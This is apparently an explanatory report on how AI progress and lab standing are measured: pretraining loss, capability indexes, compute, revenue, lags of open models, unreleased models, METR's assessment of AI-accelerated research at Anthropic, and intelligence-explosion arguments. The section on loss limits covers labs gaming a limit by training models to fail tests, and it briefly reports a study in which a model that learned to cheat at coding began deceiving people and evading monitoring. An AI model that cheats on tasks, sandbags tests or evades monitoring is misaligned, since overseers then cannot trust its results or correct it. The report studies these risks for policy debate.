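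With real data, a computer estimates all these values at once. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the companion page *Epoch AI*. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public tests, so the two sets of tests are only weakly linked, and Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's. The size of a unit is also arbitrary. Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year in the framework behind its index, while Ivanov quotes a rate of 16.6 points a year for the index itself.

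An index becomes unreliable at the top of the scale, where a superintelligence would be. Suppose the hardest benchmark available has a difficulty of 3. The formula gives a capability of 9.9 to a model that scores 99.9% on it, and 12.2 to one that scores 99.99%. That difference is more than two-thirds of the gap between P and R, but it comes from nine questions in ten thousand, and a few mistakes in the answer key would outweigh it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. That removes the ceiling, but nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is until somebody solves it.

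The score also depends on which benchmarks are included. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so an index is likely to give little weight to research judgement, which METR found to be models' weakest area. This bias may partly explain why GPT-4.5 scores below o3. The OpenAI staff who presented GPT-4.5 said that lower loss made a model more intelligent "in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". If they were right, a set of benchmarks would miss much of the benefit. But the claim also suited OpenAI, whose expensive new model had not done especially well on tests.

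### When a measure becomes a limit

Pachocki wants labs to promise not to go below certain losses until they can understand and monitor their models better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. Kaplan's other two objections are to using loss as a limit in this way.

He argues that a limit on loss would be easy to evade. Labs have had no reason to report a false loss so far, because they want it to be low and use it to plan their own research, but a limit would give them a reason to overstate it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes his point that a lab could make its loss look worse with almost no effort, for example by changing how it trains the model, without making the model weaker.

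If a lab cut the probability of every sensible token by a tenth and gave the difference to gibberish, the loss would rise by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. A model at 0.76 would then score 0.865, close to GPT-4.5, even though it still ranked the sensible tokens in the same order. In Ivanov's more extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. An inspector would notice either trick. Subtler ones, such as leaving most code out of the first stage of training and teaching it later, would be much harder to tell from an ordinary research decision.

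Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control, which economists now call Goodhart's law. A capability index has the same weakness. A lab that faced a limit could train its model to fail a few of the tests, and a lab that wanted to be first could train its model on tasks that closely resemble the tests.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers the more dangerous way to improve a model. A model rewarded for success may learn to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites a November 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks also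 began to deceive people and evade monitoring. Labs could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica points out, and then improve their models very quickly once the limit was lifted.

Before Kaplan replied, Ajeya Cotra of METR had called perplexity a natural thing to track and to set limits on, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. One of her colleagues, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, thought limiting perplexity was much better than limiting compute alone, because a large part of recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan would still track loss, but together with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A lab would find it harder to fake all four measurements than to fake loss alone.

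### Where superintelligence would be on these scales

Every general definition of superintelligence compares AI with people, and loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, is a poor way to do that. People are so bad at this task that GPT-2 was already better at it in 2019, when it could barely stay on topic for a page. If superintelligence meant beating people at next-token prediction, AI would have reached it by then.

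People could take the tests that make up a capability index, but item response theory, in its simple form, gives each test-taker a single level of capability. That works tolerably for models, since one that is better at physics is usually better at law too, but not for a physicist who has never studied law. A tester could give each benchmark to the best specialists in its subject and combine their results into one score. However, a model that beat the combined score might still score below the specialists in several subjects.

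A lab could pick a number without comparing models to people, as a legislature picks a voting age, but loss and index score can rank the same models in opposite orders. Of GPT-4.5 and o3, only GPT-4.5 would have crossed a threshold set at a loss of 0.88, and only o3 would have crossed one set at an index score of 140. A loss threshold of 0.70 on OpenAI's code also could not be applied to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI could not say in advance what a model at that loss would be able to do.

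Neither number can define superintelligence, but both help track one lab's progress towards it. OpenAI's losses began to fall much faster in 2026. Anthropic's November model improved sharply on both loss and the index, which is better evidence of a real advance than an improvement on either alone. Both numbers are also quick to produce. A lab can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and a sudden drop would be a good reason to start arranging the slow, expensive comparisons with human experts.

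## How can outsiders tell which lab is ahead?

Outsiders can look at what a lab has, such as chips, money and researchers, or at what it has produced, mainly its released models. The two kinds of evidence point to different companies. OpenAI probably had the most compute at the end of 2025, but Anthropic now has more revenue and the highest-scoring public model on at least one major index. Both companies also have stronger models that they haven't released to the public.

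### Compute

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published figures for its compute over several years, and it reports them as electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts these figures into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. By that measure, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years while its power grew less than tenfold, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

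For the other labs, Epoch combines whatever power figures they disclose with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers. These are its estimates for December 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

| Lab | Compute in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251 to 2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008 to 2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842 to 1,717 |
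| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606 to 1,638 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551 to 700 |

OpenAI's narrow lead over Google DeepMind may not be real. If the two estimates are independent and their errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI was ahead. The range for DeepMind is wide because Google owns a huge number of chips but also uses them for other AI products and rents them to cloud customers, so outsiders have to guess DeepMind's share. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rent nearly all their compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

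A lab's total compute is also a poor guide to how much research it can do. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. If Anthropic had kept a hypothetical 70% of its compute for research, it would have had 833,000 H100-equivalents for research to OpenAI's 872,000, a much smaller gap than the one in total compute.

The table is a year old, which is a long time in this industry. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's total compute in use nine months earlier. H100-equivalents are also becoming a less suitable unit, because running AI agents depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw calculation. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Two labs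 with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore be able to run quite different numbers of agents.

Spending figures are more recent. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and other infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, Dina (2026) reports from the company's filing that compute cost 58% of that quarter's revenue. With revenue of $17 billion, that comes to $9.9 billion, which agrees with the first figure.

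At that rate Anthropic would spend about $40 billion a year, while OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling, so if both trends continued, Anthropic would catch up in about nine months. This estimate slightly favors Anthropic because it compares one late quarter of Anthropic's spending with OpenAI's average for the whole year.

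Neither company can grow this fast indefinitely. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute doesn't go to frontier AI, so the labs can take a larger share of the total for a while.

OpenAI also has the bigger plans. In April it told investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. According to 龙's September article *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, which is based on reporting by The Information, Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts over the previous 11 months, on top of the one or two it had already secured. Anthropic may also have unannounced contracts. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that Anthropic's later filing puts its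 planned spending at more than $895 billion, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. In August, OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030.

A lab's planned data center capacity is weak evidence that it is ahead, because sites, grid connections, permits and parts can all take longer than expected to secure. A lab can also lose capacity that is already running. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for servers until May 2029, but either side can reportedly cancel with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, the contract would account for more than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2, but rents capacity to competitors of its own AI lab.

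Chinese labs have much less computing capacity. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. This suggests that Chinese companies find it hard to build the largest clusters with Chinese chips, though one site can't show how much compute the whole country has.

### Money and staff

Revenue has changed more clearly within a year than any other indicator. In August 2025, OpenAI's annual run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) was $13 billion. Anthropic's was well below that and had reached only $9 billion by the end of the year. According to Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), Anthropic's run rate was reportedly $65 billion by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August.

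Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in sales, but that doesn't make it the better research lab. 龙 attributes this year's surge in demand to two products, Claude Code and Cowork, and a company can sell a great deal of coding help without being close to superintelligence. Revenue matters more as a way to pay for chips. But *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth. If so, the lab with more revenue won't necessarily get more compute.

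Revenue may be a poor predictor of capability. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, yet in December the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public American one.

Losses are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, which Rubio-Licht attributes largely to computing costs. But even with free compute, it would have lost over $13 billion. A loss that size may reflect accounting charges as well as money spent on research.

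Outsiders know little about the labs' staff numbers and costs. Media reports suggest that OpenAI's headcount has been growing about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold, but since 2024 market researchers' headcount figures for OpenAI have been about double the media's. Epoch AI tried to break down three companies' costs but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

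Headcount doesn't measure talent. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* compares six younger labs. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion but employs only about 50 people, and FutureSearch could confirm from public information that just two of them were senior staff at the three biggest labs. Reflection AI, an American start-up, grew from about 60 people to 230 in a year. Its first model, Beam 1.0, came out in October and scored 30 on an index where fifth place required 54. Reflection clearly isn't at the frontier, but outsiders can't tell whether Safe Superintelligence is, because it has deliberately released nothing.

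### Effective compute

*Algorithmic efficiency*, which depends on both compute and talent, is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers estimate it by working out how much compute would reproduce an old result today. Genewein and colleagues use the example of AlexNet, a 2012 program that made a famous advance in image recognition. The compute needed to match it has since fallen about threefold a year.

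They use that threefold gain to estimate that *effective compute*, compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grows about 11-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3). But one of the studies they cite estimates algorithmic gains at about sixfold a year, which would make effective compute grow about 22.5-fold a year.

Outsiders can use the same multiplication to compare two labs. If Lab A has a million chips and Lab B has half a million, but Lab B's algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient, then Lab B has 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 times as much effective compute as Lab A. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, Lab A will reach Lab B's present level in only about five weeks.

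By Epoch's central estimates, Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. To match OpenAI's effective compute, Anthropic would have needed algorithms about 1.46 times as efficient. That is a lead of roughly four months if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or two and a half months if it grows sixfold. A good research team could plausibly achieve a lead of that size.

Nobody outside the companies can check whether Anthropic has such an advantage. To measure a lab's efficiency, outsiders would need to know how much compute went into a model as well as how good it is. Our World in Data, a research publication, reported on December 2 that about half of the notable AI models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, about 940 septillion calculations, and the seven highest estimates are all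 for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic may be getting better results from less compute, or its largest models may be among those with no figure. Outsiders can't settle this by comparing the loss curves that the two companies published in November and December, because each company tests on its own code.

### From points to months

Finished models are easier to compare. Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis score the labs' public models on capability indexes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on December 3 with 368 points on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places on Epoch's index.

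Points on an index mean little by themselves, so analysts convert them into time. The simplest way is to divide the gap by the rate of progress:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

A lab that trails by 5 points on an index that rises 15 points a year is 4 months behind (12 × 5 ÷ 15).

Converting a gap in points into months depends on how fast models are improving. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, which it equates to four months. At the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov quotes for the same index, gaining 8 points would take nearly six months. A four-month lag implies 24 points a year, so the best models may have been improving faster than the long-run average.

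Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, similarly converted METR's time horizons into a lag in months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so open models are 5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months behind.

Raschka's method measures the lag without needing a rate. For each major open-weight release, he finds the first day on which a public closed model had scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. A lab that releases rarely will therefore look weakest just before a launch.

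Looking back can also exaggerate small differences, because the best score rises in steps. Suppose the best closed model scores 300 from January 1 until June 1, when a new one scores 320. An open model that scores 300 on July 1 is six months behind, but one that scores 301 that day is only one month behind.

This may help explain why two analyses disagree about the same few weeks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag peaks at nearly ten months around the December 2024 release of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. In *How far behind are open models?*, the lag is smallest around January 2025, when the same company released DeepSeek-R1. The two analyses also use different tests, and a single release can move a company far ahead of its previous position.

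The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests, even on a single day. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. This is likely because developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. The lag also varies by skill. Barry puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

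The lag of open-weight models should be kept separate from China's lag behind the United States, although people often use one to measure the other because Chinese labs make many of the best open-weight models. In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models on December 3. China's best open-weight model was about three months ahead of Ergo and about three months behind the best closed American model. This comparison leaves out any Chinese models with private weights.

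### Models that outsiders can't test

Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. This is a serious problem for any ranking. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer thought these could be released safely.

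The companies' own publications support these anonymous claims. Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude for its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kaplan's figures from December include an internal model that scores well above Fable 5.2. In August, Anthropic had already described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

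Release policy can reverse the public ranking of two labs. In a hypothetical case, both labs finish a model in March, and Lab A's scores 160 on an index while Lab B's scores 165. Lab A releases its model in April. Lab B runs safety tests until August and offers an older model that scores 150 in the meantime. From April to August, Lab A leads the public table by 10 points. If the index rises 15 points a year, Lab A appears to be eight months ahead, but Lab B is actually four months ahead.

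Something similar may have happened in August 2026. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). For several weeks, OpenAI's place in public rankings depended on older models. On September 1, the company said it would soon release Astra widely but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Public testers measuring those abilities at launch could have underestimated the model.

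Safeguards can also affect scores. Mozilla points out that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks, so another model may take over some requests. The scores therefore reflect what customers get, which makes them less useful for judging what the lab can build.

Outsiders can't correct for all this by assuming that one company is always slower to release than the other, because that changed in 2026 too. Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI. In August, in what Axios called a "script flip", Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, around the same week that OpenAI was slowing down.

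Comparing the labs could soon get harder. Mills reports a debate about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently and sell only products based on them. If that happens, public rankings would compare only what the labs choose to sell, and every frontier lab would be nearly as hard to judge as Safe Superintelligence is now. Outsiders would have to rely on leaks, company reports, audits and published discoveries. A discovery can show a model's minimum level of ability, as the Riemann proof does for mathematics, but a lab that publishes nothing may have a weak model or may be keeping its results secret.

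### How far is the leader from superintelligence?

All these indicators compare labs with one another, and the ranking could be the same whether superintelligence is one year away or twenty. Mills reports that the companies' internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, but doesn't say how close they are to doing so.

Compute can't show how close a lab is to superintelligence, because nobody knows how much a superintelligence would need. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, reaching the required amount would take two years if it is 100 times today's level and four years if it is 10,000 times. If today's methods can't produce a superintelligence, more compute won't help. Index scores have the same limitation, since no one has established which score would correspond to superintelligence.

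Today's ranking of labs is fairly good evidence about who will reach superintelligence first if it is a year away, but poor evidence if it is five years away. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead. If it will reach superintelligence in a year, its rival must make 15 months' worth of progress in 12 to tie, which means working 25% faster. If the leader needs five years, the rival must make 63 months' worth of progress in 60, which means working only 5% faster. The growth rates of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue and compute spending have differed by much more than that.

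## Would automated AI research turn a small lead into a lasting one?

A lab that is a few months behind can catch up over several years by working slightly faster, if the leader doesn't speed up. But labs now use their own models to do AI research, so the lab with the best model may also make the fastest progress on its next one. In the simplest case, the other lab stays the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows much larger.

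### The feedback loop

I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines, but a much weaker system is enough to start the process. A lab trains a model that can write code and run experiments. Its researchers then use the model, often before the public can, to find better algorithms and training methods. These lead to a more capable model, which does more of the next round of research.

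The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. A lab with a multiplier of 3 does in one month the research that would otherwise take three months.

Suppose Lab A and Lab B follow the same path, with B six months behind. Once a lab reaches a certain level of capability, called the takeoff point here, AI permanently speeds up its research. The table shows A's lead in months of progress at the pre-takeoff speed.

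| Months since A reached the takeoff point | Gap if research doubles in speed | Gap if research becomes ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 33 |
| 6 | 12 | 60 |
| 12 | 12 | 60 |

Suppose lab A reaches the takeoff point six months before lab B. If research then runs at double speed, A will have made 12 months of ordinary progress past that point by the time B reaches it. At ten times the speed, A will have made 60 months of progress. After that, both labs move equally fast and the gap in capability stops growing. If research kept getting faster, the gap would keep growing. In either case, B would reach each level of capability six months after A.

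In the doubled case, an analyst who converted A's lead from index points to months using last year's rate of progress would wrongly report that the lead had grown to a year.

A six-month lead also matters more when research is faster. Suppose lab A reaches the takeoff point six months before lab B, and superintelligence lies 30 months of ordinary progress beyond that point. If research after takeoff runs at ten times the ordinary speed, A reaches superintelligence in three months, while B is still three months short of takeoff and working at the ordinary pace. If it runs at double speed, A needs 15 months, and by then B has covered 18 of the 30 months of progress.

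### What would shorten or lengthen the lead

In practice, followers can learn some of the leader's ideas instead of rediscovering them. If B learned of each of A's ideas two months after A had it and needed another month to put it to use, the lead would shrink from six months to about three. Ideas spread through published papers and through researchers who change jobs. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would help competitors, since METR reports that the company withheld information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

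B could catch up faster by stealing A's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the stolen copy were a month old, B would be a month behind, however many years' worth of ordinary progress A had made in that month. A's lead could soon grow again, because B would also need A's training methods and enough chips to build the next model.

More compute lengthens a lead. Suppose B has fewer chips and does research at three-quarters of A's speed once both have passed the takeoff point. If A's research becomes ten times faster, A covers the 30 months of research in three months and B in four, so the lead grows from six months to seven. If A's research only doubles in speed, A needs 15 months and B needs 20, so the lead grows to 11. A shortage of chips therefore delays a follower less in a very fast takeoff than in a slow one.

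The leader may find it easier to pay for those chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a second loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute. He estimated that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. This loop is slower than the one inside the lab, since data centers take a long time to build.

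Pauses have the simplest effect, because they change the gap by their own length. If B stopped all research for two months, it would fall eight months behind, and if A stopped for six months, the two would be level. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, which can have set it back by at most 11 days. Anthropic has used the same reasoning to argue against pausing alone. According to Tom's Hardware, it said that a halt by one company would change who leads but have no wider benefit.

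### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

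Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores on it rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, dating them by when most employees got access. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, a rate equal to about two years of earlier progress in one year.

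The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would hardly count as an acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also noted that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the doubling is Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and it would be a mistake to assume that the same speed-up will continue and produce a growing lead.

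METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed by October 2026, although other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus.

Together, METR's two central guesses imply a progress multiplier below 2. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed without AI. The multiplier on overall progress is then 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

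Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify but said the details were commercially sensitive.

The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public statements did not closely match its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was true but gave readers a poor idea of how close the estimate was to 2. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's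 Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's assessment suggests that a real acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but it covers only that company. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind have sped up just as much, Anthropic's lead or lag in months may not have changed.

### How much of the research AI does

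In September 2026, Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including an index of how much AI research Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouping them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated that kind of task from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely by itself.

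By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people only supervised. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not reach AL5 on any of it.

The rise is large, but Claude was judging its own contribution, and the number of tasks it does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times faster (1 ÷ 0.74). The larger gains must come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

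Anthropic also measured how it divided its compute from July 13 to 20 between AI development and safety research. It cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the split doesn't show how much effort goes into safety. One week is also a short sample, and a single large training run could change the result. METR had planned to check the split, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway. The company says it will let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor such figures in future.

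Other measures give much bigger numbers. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used several standard economic models to estimate what that increase would mean if the code's quality had not fallen. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

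In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had discussed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and argued that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

### Why doubled progress needs much faster researchers

A twelvefold gain for staff and a doubling for the company could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. The twelvefold gain is in labor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one where the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI help if every technical employee could work four hours for each hour that passed. That labor goes into finding better algorithms, which combine with more compute to produce more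 capable models, and some of the speed-up is lost at each stage.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimated how much. Faster research doesn't make the supply of training chips grow any faster, so if overall progress is to double, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. She puts the necessary speed-up at about 2.5 to 3. Genewein and colleagues' growth rates for effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic gains) give a similar answer:

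speed-up needed in algorithms = 2 + ln(yearly growth in compute) ÷ ln(yearly gain from algorithms)

With compute growing 3.75-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, this is 2 + 1.32 ÷ 1.10, or 3.2.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so that progress in algorithms rises with the square root of each. To triple the rate of progress with the same chips, a lab would need nine times as much labor. Allowing for a smaller speed-up, she gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Staff reported a similar figure, but the agreement is limited evidence because she describes her estimate as very uncertain and the staff gave theirs by voting with emoji.

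### The case for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, is the warning with the most prominent signatories. It has more than 20 authors, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). All wrote in a personal capacity.

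The argument for a large speed-up rests mainly on the number of researchers. Only a few thousand people do frontier AI research today. Once AI can do the same work, a lab can run copies equivalent to millions more, and every improvement in the models makes that workforce larger or better. Tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026), a year of progress could shrink to five weeks, about ten times faster than today.

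AI 2027's takeoff forecast, from April 2025, gives much higher numbers. The forecasters guessed how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then divided by the progress multiplier. They put the multiplier at 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman researcher, 250 for a superintelligent researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence in general. They thought getting from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one would take people about 19 years without AI. If the multiplier rises smoothly from 25 to 250 along the way, that step takes between three and four months. The result depends almost entirely on the guesses for the 19 years and the multiplier, both of which are about systems that nobody has seen.

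Events have so far moved faster than many forecasters expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's finding several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows this question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Cotra thinks that extending the trend, with each speed-up leading to the next, would produce superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

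### The case against

New ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so automated research will keep accelerating AI progress only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham addressed this question in a July 2026 note for METR on the economics of recursive self-improvement.

Much depends on the details, as a simple example shows. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips and takes six months to double its efficiency for the first time. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. The table shows how many months each doubling takes.

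| Assumption | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, and only labor matters | 6 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| The same, but labor and experiments matter equally | 6 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Each doubling needs 3 times as much research, and only labor matters | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 20.3 |

Only the assumptions in the top row lead to an explosion. In the middle row, twice as many researchers share the same chips for their experiments, so they get only 1.41 times as much done, which isn't enough to keep up with the growing difficulty. The shortage of chips is less severe in practice because labs keep buying more and better algorithms reduce the compute some experiments need. But to find out whether a method works at the largest scale, a lab still has to pay for a very large training run and wait for it to finish.

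Tasks that AI can't do would also hold research back. If AI made 90% of the work ten times faster and left the other 10% unchanged, the whole would go only 5.3 times faster. Even if the 90% took no time at all, the whole would go only ten times faster. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

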